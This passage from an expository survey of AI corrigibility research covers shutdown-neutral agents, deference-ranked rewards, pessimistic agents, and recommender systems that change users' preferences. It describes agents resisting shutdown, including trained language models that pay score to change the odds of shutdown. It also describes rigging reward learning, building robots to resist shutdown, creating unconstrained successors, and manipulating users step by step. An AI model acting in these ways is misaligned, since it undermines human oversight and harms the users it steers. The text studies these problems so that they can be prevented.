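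Under the stronger rule, an agent can prefer to resist shutdown when surviving would be evidence of its own power. Suppose an agent expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives, because its survival would show that it is capable. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

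Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent steals $2 instead of earning $1, even though the theft makes early shutdown 99% likely and early shutdown would cost its user another $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing.

### Training agents to be neutral

To train for this pattern, researchers need to reward random choice between lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, put a simulated agent in a gridworld with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. Each run lasted four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The agent repeated the run 64 times without remembering what it had done before. On run i, a coin of value c earned

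λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. On the third run, with two lengths available, this multiplies the reward by 1.11 if the agent has never chosen the length before and by 0.9 if it has chosen it twice. The agent can't remember which length is due, so its best policy is to choose each one half the time and collect the best coins for that length.

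Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. They measured usefulness by the share of the coin value available at its chosen length that the agent collected. The agents trained with this reward averaged 0.9945 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents averaged 0.199 and 0.936.

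In a second gridworld, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times the other. A score of 0.5 means the agent chooses the rarer length about 11% of the time, so these agents still chose at random but could strongly favor one length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 unseen ones. With two standard training algorithms, the new reward produced neutrality scores of about 0.75 and 0.77 and raised usefulness by 11% and 18% compared with ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training worlds too closely.

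The fuller web version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the step from random choice to refusing to give up score to change the odds of shutdown, which none of the work above does. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written prompts in which each option led to a definite length. They then gave the models 500 prompts in which they could accept lower scores to change the odds of shutdown. In one, a model drafting a mayor's speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and early shutdown is 60% likely. It can lower that chance to 30%, but then its scores will be 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, although it lowers the score for either shutdown time.

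| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Prompts where paying was the likelier choice, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.297 | 59.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.418 | 0.227 | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training moved both models towards what Neutrality predicts, on a kind of problem they hadn't practised. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models would still pay in about a quarter of cases if they sampled their answers. They were also answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown, and their own shutdown wasn't at stake.

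### Comparing options within each learned reward

Thornley mentions a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that similar conditions could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within contexts but not between them. Learned rewards are a natural case. The extension here, which is not one of Thornley's results, replaces "given each length" with "given each learned reward", so the agent has no preference between ending up with R_B and ending up with R_D.

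Suppose that if the child asks its mother, she will say "banker" with probability 0.9, but asking her reduces the child's reward by 1. If it asks its father, he will say "banker" with probability 0.5, and asking him doesn't reduce the reward.

| Choice | Chance of learning R_B | Score if it learns R_B | Score if it learns R_D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 |
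| Ask the father | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

A child that maximises expected reward asks its mother, accepting less reward under each goal to make the easier goal more likely. If it instead compares options only within each learned reward, it asks its father, because doing so yields 10 rather than 9 if it learns R_B and 1 rather than 0 if it learns R_D.

The rule prevents the child from sacrificing reward with certainty here, even though the learning process is riggable. This holds more generally, because such a sacrifice lowers the average score given each learned reward. The rule therefore selects the better policy, provided that both policies could lead to the same set of learned rewards.

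That condition fails when the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother can lead only to R_B and asking the father only to R_D, so the two options have no learned reward in common and the rule doesn't apply. The child has no preference between them and chooses at random. Half the time it asks its mother, which earns one unit less than asking its father under both reward functions.

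Thornley answers the matching problem about shutdown by arguing that a competent agent never gives a possible length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could change that probability. If the child likewise thinks each parent has even a one-in-a-million chance of giving the unexpected answer, the rule applies again and the child asks its father. Its choice then depends entirely on comparing outcomes it almost certainly won't see.

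Realistic doubt helps less when the child can refuse to ask. In the gridworld of Armstrong and colleagues, a robot that asks neither parent keeps an even mix of R_B and R_D, which is a different learned reward from either function alone. The rule therefore doesn't stop the robot from avoiding a question whose answer it would dislike.

The rule also fails to prevent manipulation that changes which goal goes with which situation. In the chess example, the rule recommends swapping the reward functions and then losing on purpose, because this gives the agent a better score whether it ends up with R_white or R_black.

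Thornley discusses a similar problem with shutdown, adapted from Soares and colleagues' "managing the news". A coin toss determines whether an agent's last step would earn 3 dollars or nothing, and people are likely to shut the agent down before that step if it would earn the 3. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only in that case. The robot raises the agent's expected score given late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3 and doesn't change its expected score given early shutdown, so a neutral agent builds it. Thornley replies that once the agent has seen the coin, it no longer wants to spend resources on resisting, so it must be able to bind itself beforehand, which usually takes resources too.

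### Whether the gaps in preference would last

Critics argue that a series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences worse off. Suppose the dishwashing robot is due to wash nine plates in two hours. It might swap this for the one-hour history, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for eight plates in two hours. It would end up with something worse than it started with, even though it disliked neither trade. If the robot notices this danger, it might fill the gaps in its preferences, and would then have preferences about when it shuts down.

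Thornley replies that the robot can protect itself by choosing resolutely, as McClennen proposed. It can plan never to end up with eight plates when it could have kept nine, and so refuse the second swap. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes a preference depend on what happened earlier. Thornley says this hardly matters to a designer, who only needs to know that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. The reply shows that the robot doesn't have to complete its preferences, but not that a trained agent's preferences would stay incomplete.

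It also weakens Thornley's answer to managing the news. An agent that can stick to a plan could plan to resist shutdown after one result of the coin toss, without building anything. Designers would need an agent that sticks to plans that avoid losing trades but abandons plans to resist shutdown.

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents also break the independence axiom, which exposes them to a different set of losing trades and could give them a reason to change their preferences. Thornley expects this change to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks that an agent using as few resources as possible would probably make the change openly enough for people to notice.

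### Ranking deference above the task

An agent with complete preferences could still put some objectives ahead of others, so that no task reward makes up for bypassing a person. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs such an assistant for a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send messages. The assistant receives five scores, in descending order of priority:

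- **Deference:** 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting immediately or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything it tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing what it could achieve on a range of other objectives.
- **Task reward:** a score between −B and B for the work itself.

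The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅. One of Nayebi's conditions on the weights is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B × α₅

Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 2α₁ to the total. Acting instead of waiting can add at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2B × α₅ through the truthfulness, low-impact and task scores combined. The condition makes 2α₁ larger than this, so those three scores can never outweigh deference.

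Nayebi describes this ranking as lexicographic, which normally means that a lower objective matters only when all the higher ones are tied. A strict lexicographic ranking breaks the continuity axiom, because even a tiny change in the chance of disobedience would outweigh any task reward. The assistant satisfies the axiom because it maximises the expected value of a single weighted sum. Finite weights can still give the higher objectives priority because the task reward is bounded. For low impact, the weights guarantee this priority only when the penalty is at least a certain size.

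Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every best policy waits for the person, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has the least impact, and only then maximises task reward. If the assistant learns the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in its scores and planning. Nayebi extends these results to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. But no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever violate these requirements.

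These results alone don't guarantee that the assistant is beneficial. Nayebi shows that an agent can be open to correction and still do harm on average. The proof rules this out by assuming that the person switches the assistant off whenever she has reason to expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting it down at the start would do no harm on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to derive deference from the robot's uncertainty, whereas Nayebi's assistant defers because its designers reward it for deferring, even if it is sure that it knows best. This design gives less protection against steering, because the truthfulness score penalises false statements but not a misleading choice of true ones. If the task score were wrong, the assistant could gain by telling the person only the facts that would lead her to approve. Only the low-impact score could protect against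 this, and it covers her beliefs only if the designers include a measure of them.

### Expecting the worst from the unfamiliar

A pessimistic agent gives extra weight to bad possibilities that it can't rule out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism*, designed one that judges its plans by pessimistic models of the world and sometimes hands control to a mentor, a trusted person or program that knows how to act safely. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design and proved stronger results. They describe the earlier agent's safety guarantee as looser, and note that the earlier paper showed only that the agent eventually does about as well as one mentor, not how quickly.

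The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from trying something new and, by its own lights, a great deal to lose. Its estimate of future value is a weighted average of future rewards, so a constant reward of 0.9 has a value of 0.9. At each step it does the following:

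1. If the highest value it can expect is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3) at step t, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a longer period, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. This probability is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step 1,000,000.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose L is 1,000, and the agent assigns probability p to receiving −1,000 from now on. Even if it would otherwise receive the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is 1 − 1,001p. It therefore hands over control once p reaches about 0.2%.

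Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps, while handing over control less and less often. Their safety guarantee concerns events that a computer program could recognise from the history. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E, and

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, then the agent never brings about E by its own choice until a mentor has done so. The reason is that the agent's prior includes every computable environment, and in some of them E is followed by −L for ever. If E is new, the agent has no evidence against those environments, and if E is simple to describe, they have a substantial prior probability.

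The protection becomes expensive for complicated events, because each extra bit in the description doubles the L required. It also weakens with repetition. The agent can bring about the nth occurrence of E only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

If the right-hand side is 1,000, for example, the guarantee covers the first 36 occurrences but not the 37th.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent cannot be computed exactly and that it avoids harmless as well as harmful novelty, including results better than any mentor could achieve. They also warn that it might create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

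Pessimism makes unfamiliar ways of steering what an agent learns look risky, but the agent still has a motive to steer. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step by asking its owner honest questions, and could earn 1 per step by manipulating her in an untried way. If it thinks there is a 0.1% chance that manipulation would instead lead to −1,000 per step from then on, the expected value of manipulation is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001 per step, so it asks honestly. If it comes to believe that the chance is below about 0.01%, the expected value rises above 0.9 and it manipulates her.

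Ebtekar and Cohen's agent observes its rewards directly and doesn't learn a reward function in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues. But the same reasoning applies to the child that knows its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". If the child has seen mentors ask either parent many times without disaster, asking its mother is familiar, and pessimism gives it no reason to ask its father instead.

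## When the human preferences to be learned can themselves change

An agent that treats its reward as a fact about what a person wants can still choose its own goal if it can change what the person wants. If a robot persuades its owner to say yes to something she doesn't want, it learns nothing from her answer. But if it persuades her to want it, her yes is honest and the robot's belief about her wishes is correct. In the earlier example of an action worth either 10 or −20 to the owner, a robot that treated the reward as a fact did better by asking her honestly (8) than by persuading her to say yes (4). If the persuasion makes her like the action whatever she wanted before, persuading her is worth 10, more than asking her honestly.

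Whether the learning process is uninfluenceable then depends on which of her wishes the designers want the robot to learn. The robot's actions this afternoon can't change what she wanted this morning, but they can change what she will want tonight. A process that learns what she will want tonight is therefore riggable, even if the robot never misreads her.

### A reward function that depends on the person

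Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of possible states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The new model adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects how she would judge the system's behaviour, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. One rule covers changes to the world and to the person:

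T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes expected total reward as measured by R_θ at every step, including steps when the person is in a different state. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the system could bring about. Carroll and colleagues assume the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a lack of information.

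Their main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if the system showed them and has his original outlook if it did nothing.

| What the system does at one step | Score by Bob's original reward function | Score by his reward function once converted |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |
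| Does nothing | 10 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy can be best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. Showing him the content at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, while leaving him alone earns 10 at every step. Over two steps, showing the content totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. The totals are 100 and 30 over three steps, and 800 and 100 over ten, so a system that plans over three or more steps converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this total.

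One defense of the result is that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right. This assumes that his scores at different times can be added up and that 100 from the converted Bob outweighs −100 from the original one, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. If the original Bob's penalty grew with the number of steps, to reflect how strongly he objects, until conversion was no longer optimal, the converted Bob could raise his scores in reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never settle.

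### The would-be poet

An alternative is to score everything by Bob's initial preferences. The system then leaves him alone, as he would wish. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it keeps him one. If he starts to drift away from those beliefs, it shows him more conspiracy content to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because each time he would ask for more of the same.

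They also describe a version of the computer game *Overcooked* in which a person comes to enjoy a kitchen task more by doing it. Someone who at first cares only about delivering plates might try carrying an onion to help the team's score. A robot that serves the person's initial preferences has a reason to stop them from carrying it. If the robot instead adds up the person's reactions as they occur, it has a reason to keep them away from the plates. Each plate requires three onions, so a person who likes carrying onions earns more reward than one who likes delivering plates.

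An AI assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can also change them, even if it doesn't aim to. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Becoming a poet would change his preferences. He would hate it, and his new reward function would assign −10 to each step. An assistant that judges by his initial ambition would still get him to write and keep him writing.

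The current-reward agent similarly ignores changes to its own reward function, and this example shows why the method doesn't apply neatly to people. If an agent acquires a new goal, its owner may lose only some work, whereas Derek has to live with his new preferences.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system might maximise. The objectives differ mainly in which of the person's reward functions scores each step. The last two columns give the best policy for Bob and Derek under each objective, assuming Bob starts out unconverted and the system plans far enough ahead.

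| Objective | How it scores the steps | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the reward function the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Every step by the one the person has at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial reward | Every step by the one the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
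| Natural-shift reward | Each step by an average of the ones the person might have had by then without the system, weighted by their probabilities | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only policies that leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged are allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The present step only, by the person's present reward function | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
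| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designers consider correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unanimous approval | By every reward function the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward is attractive because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand their experiences better afterwards. But it ignores every earlier view, so it gives the system even more freedom. It favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once, because the converted Bob will then score that action at 100. With final reward, the assistant's best policy is to make Derek write almost until the end and then stop, so that the Derek who looks back on those years has his old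 ambition again.

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in by following the changes people's preferences would have gone through without AI. It resembles counterfactual learning with inaction as the default policy. It still fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the assistant serves his ambition. It also doesn't reward the system for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

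The constrained objective lets the system please a person as much as it can without having any influence on how that person's preferences change. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this means the system can do nothing. A tutoring program could hardly work under this rule, because a good tutor changes what pupils enjoy and care about.

A myopic system can't gain by changing future rewards, because it doesn't count them. But some influence raises reward immediately. Encouraging Derek earns high reward right away, as judged by his present ambition, and if Bob has already been converted, the system keeps showing him conspiracies.

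Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right reward function. They might choose what the person would want if they were better informed, an idea Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 and called "coherent extrapolated volition". But the objective was supposed to help the designers decide whose view should count, and privileged reward requires them to decide that first. Even a well-chosen function can lead the system to shift the person's preferences away from it, as Derek's ambition does.

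The unanimity rule, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows any influence that all the person's possible selves would accept. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved according to one reward function without getting worse according to another. Doing nothing always passes, and it is often the only policy that does, because a single reward function that rates every other policy worse than doing nothing is enough to rule them all out.

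The unanimity rule can also be too permissive. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score under his original reward function to 0, but the anxious Charlie scores his life at −5. Carroll and colleagues list this as the best policy under the rule and mark it as hard to assess.

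It passes because the anxious reward function includes a penalty for the anxiety whatever the AI does. By that function, drinking two units is bad and drinking one would be worse, so the anxious Charlie approves. The comparison never penalizes the AI for making him anxious. More generally, reward functions in this model score actions and states of the world, but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people's reward functions score such changes directly.

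### Two stories with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and being left alone scores 10. Once she is energised, a nudge scores 100 and being left alone scores −100. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same structure and numbers as Bob's, so any formula that takes only these as input must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone, no such formula is right in both cases.

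The model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Designers could add it if they knew what it was and how to measure it. For instance, Diana may have bought the trainer because she wanted someone to push her, while the content that converts Bob may be false. But a system that learns only from how people rate its actions could easily end up with the same numbers in both cases.

Designers who include the person's cognitive state in the state of the world and use one reward function for everything still have to decide how that function should score a moment when the person's present and future selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem with a single fixed reward function that depends on the whole history. As with the child that asks its mother for an easy goal, using a single function makes the system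 consistent but doesn't justify the choice of function.

### Choosing for one's other selves

People face the same problem when they make large decisions about their own lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as becoming a parent, which can change what a person cares about and which the person can't fully imagine beforehand. Such choices are hard to settle by expected utility because the person doesn't know what value the outcome will have for them. If they can't say how their later self would value parenthood, a system that learns from them can't find out just by asking them now.

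Parfit offers a case in which the earlier self seems to have authority. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an ethically important sense the older man is not the person she made the promise to. An AI assistant that reasoned this way would sometimes disobey its owner's present instructions out of loyalty to the owner's earlier self. Such loyalty might be right in the nobleman's case, but in an AI assistant it would conflict with the requirement that people can correct the agent.

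Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should count the values of all their selves. He compares a person to a company whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self runs the company for now and must decide on behalf of them all. The value of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s, if one does a) × Σ_i α_(s,i) × U_(s,i)

Each state s specifies how the world goes and what values the person has at each time. U_(s,i) is the utility that the self at time i gives to the world in that state, and α_(s,i) is that self's weight. In each state the weights add up to 1. The probabilities are the present self's.

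The rule counts how much each self likes the world it actually lives in, which has a surprising consequence that Pettigrew illustrates with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, and then eats the ice cream. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

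| | Lemon sorbet | Chocolate ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| After the first pill | 9 | 10 |
| After the second pill | −10 | −9 |

Pettigrew thinks one should obviously choose the first menu, which yields 9 instead of −9. But the ice cream is better by both utility functions, so this choice fits Armstrong and colleagues' definition of sacrificing reward with certainty.

The choice seems sensible because the numbers measure how much the diner enjoys dessert, and a pill can change that. The case for the child asking its mother is much weaker if R_B and R_D are meant to measure how worthwhile each career is, because choosing whom to ask doesn't change that. Designers therefore need to know what their reward functions measure before they forbid this kind of sacrifice.

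### Pettigrew's weights applied to Bob

Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they make it too easy to abandon one's values. In his example, Aneri has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Suppose her past and present selves give police work a utility of 2, but training for the police would change her values so that her future self gave it 18. All her selves give conservation work 6. She should then join the police if the weight of her future self is more than

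(6 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 1/4

With three equally weighted selves it is 1/3, so she should join. The same arithmetic could imply that someone living under oppression should learn to value it instead of fighting it, a conclusion Pettigrew calls monstrous in some cases.

He therefore lets the weights depend on how closely the present self is connected to each of the others. A past self may deserve weight because it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. A self may get less weight if it is distant, and so shares fewer memories and beliefs with the present self, or if it has very different values.

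Suppose Bob applies this method to himself, and w is the total weight of his converted selves. Conversion is then worth 100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100. Leaving him alone is worth 10, so he should accept conversion if w is above 0.55. With one present self and two future ones, all weighted equally, w is 2/3. Conversion is then worth about 33, which is the three-step real-time total of 100 divided by three. Equal weighting therefore leads to conversion for the same reason that real-time reward does. If Bob gives his converted selves less weight because their values are so far from his own, he can keep w below 0.55.

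An AI that wanted Bob to accept conversion could still make him a more fervent believer. If the converted Bob's score is K instead of 100, the threshold falls to 110 / (K + 100), which is 10% when K is 1,000 and about 1.1% when K is 10,000. Pettigrew anticipates this problem in another example, and argues that a self with more extreme values is further away and so gets less weight. This solves the problem only if the weight falls fast enough, and Pettigrew doesn't specify a rate. If the weight is 1 divided by the distance K + 100 between the two selves' scores for conversion, conversion never wins, however large K is. If it is 1 divided by the square root of that distance, conversion wins once K is above 12,000.

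The AI could also change Bob gradually. Suppose the first small step towards conspiracy thinking is worth −1 to the present Bob and 2 to the slightly changed Bob who would result, while staying put is worth 0 to both. The two are so alike that the changed Bob gets a weight of 0.4. The step is then worth 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so Bob takes it. The changed Bob then sets the weights from his own position when he faces the next small step. Bob might have refused the first step if he had seen the whole sequence at the start, but the AI only needs to show him one step at a time.

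These objections apply more to letting an AI maximise the weighted sum than to using it as advice for people. Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should choose, and a person who wants to reach the right decision has no reason to manipulate the weights.

### Which influence is legitimate

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between preference change in general, permissible preference change, and manipulation. The examples of Bob and Diana show that we can't tell these apart from the scores alone, so researchers have looked for other tests.

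A simple test is to ask people afterwards whether they approve of what was done to them. Some writers judge nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) this way. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that a nudge can lead to an experience that changes a person's values, and the person may then approve only because of that change. The converted Bob, for example, would certainly approve. Pettigrew accepts the objection and uses his weighted sum to look for a better test, but that sum has the weaknesses just described if the test is meant to guide an AI.

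Designers could instead ask people beforehand. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. If Diana bought her trainer for this purpose, her earlier request supports the nudge even though she resents it now. Franklin and colleagues likewise stress people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. Pettigrew's Giang has such a preference. He values seriousness and sees little point in joking, but would like to care a little more about frivolity, so he might welcome a friend's influence.

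Consent also has limits. The prospective parents in Paul's example can't fully know what they are agreeing to, and most people have never said how they want their tastes to develop. An AI could also influence that wish, by first making Bob want to be the kind of person who questions official accounts.

Other proposals look at how the influence works. *SHAPE* (2023) treats influence as acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrongful, and collects such properties from earlier work. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if, for example, the recommender deceives him and the trainer is honest with her. But *SHAPE* does not claim that its list is complete. A system that searches widely for ways to raise its reward may find a harmful method that nobody has listed, which the rule would allow.

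*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a legal ban on AI systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort people's preferences, because a law that covers only behaviour can miss changes in what people want. It also observes that a system which learns someone's preferences treats that person differently as a result, and so changes the preferences it is learning. The word "purposefully" could leave a gap, though, because Bob's conversion can result from adding up his reactions, without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues therefore define influence more broadly. Under their definition, an objective gives a system an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy changes how that person's preferences develop, even as a side effect.

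*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised language model could use its knowledge of a user's values, biases and emotional weak points to tailor its persuasion to them. Over a long period, the user could come to share the system's own objectives, which the paper calls "preference laundering". The model could then report the user's wishes accurately while still serving its own objectives.

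In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, making this the most disliked trait. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. But respondents sometimes attached conditions to their preferences, so a general dislike of influence doesn't show that they would object to a trainer they had hired.

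*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how much a system may change a person's preferences, both at each step and in total over a given period. If we represent preferences as probabilities of choosing different things, we can measure the change as the distance between the probabilities before and after.

Pettigrew's weights are weak against small steps. A limit on the total change addresses this, as long as it doesn't reset too often. If Bob's full conversion is a change of 1 and the system is allowed 0.2 each month, it could convert him in five months. A limit on size also restricts Diana's trainer as much as Bob's recommender, because it applies whether or not the change is good for the person.

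The limit also needs a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* says the right one depends on culture and the person's stage of development. In some settings it may be minimal intervention, and in education it may be what a human tutor would do. A baseline is harder to find for a system that chooses what Bob reads, because the people he knows are also trying to change his mind, and some of them may believe conspiracy theories.

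## Short planning horizons and the behaviour of trained systems

A recommender that converts Bob accepts a bad rating now because better ones will follow. Similarly, the household robot that unplugs its owner's keyboard gives up 0.1 units of reward to protect the tidying reward it expects in the afternoon. An agent that counted only immediate reward would have no reason to do either, so designers might prevent this kind of steering by shortening the agent's horizon, the number of steps of reward it counts.

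An ordinary reinforcement learning agent multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If designers set γ to 0, only the reward at the present step counts, and the agent is called myopic.

A myopic agent gives up larger rewards that come later. Suppose that, under every candidate reward function, a robot can earn 1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and 10 tomorrow. A myopic robot takes the 1, so it is certain to earn less than it could have. Myopia also doesn't prevent steering that brings an immediate reward. The child that asks its mother because she will say "banker" lives for only one turn, so it already has the shortest possible horizon.

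### How the horizon changes the incentive to influence people

Carroll and colleagues, who model people whose reward functions change, describe three effects of a longer planning horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes five. It also allows more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the losses. For example, converting Bob becomes worthwhile at a horizon of three steps. But a longer horizon can also reveal harm that a system with a shorter one would miss.

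They prove a theorem about the second effect in deterministic cases with two reward functions. The person starts with one, and a particular action switches them permanently to the other. The system maximises real-time reward. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then every optimal policy for a long enough horizon makes the switch.

A longer planning horizon can create an incentive to change a user's tastes, because the loss from switching occurs once while the gain recurs at every step. Suppose a user's present tastes yield a recommender a reward of 5 a day. Changing them takes ten days that yield no reward, and the new tastes then yield 6 a day. Over H days, changing the tastes yields 6 × (H − 10) and leaving them alone yields 5 × H, so changing them yields more when H is above 60. If the new tastes yield only 5.1 a day, H must be above 510. A smaller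 advantage therefore requires a longer horizon, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, and Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommender less. The numbers here are only for illustration:

| User | Reward for an ordinary article | Reward for clickbait |
|---|---|---|
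| Still trusts the recommender | 1 | 2 |
| Has lost trust | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A system with a horizon of one step always shows clickbait because it gives the higher immediate reward, 2 rather than 1 at first and 0.4 rather than 0.2 after that. A system with a horizon of two steps gets more by planning an ordinary article followed by clickbait, for a total of 3, than by planning clickbait twice, for 2.4. If it replans at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

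They conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. A designer has to know which kinds of influence increase reward quickly and which do so slowly, and that differs between applications.

### Learners that are short-sighted only on paper

Setting γ to 0 doesn't always produce a myopic learner. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three properties of an incentive: it is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, *revealed* if the learner would acquire that behaviour with enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. Myopic training is meant to leave the incentive present but not revealed.

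They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

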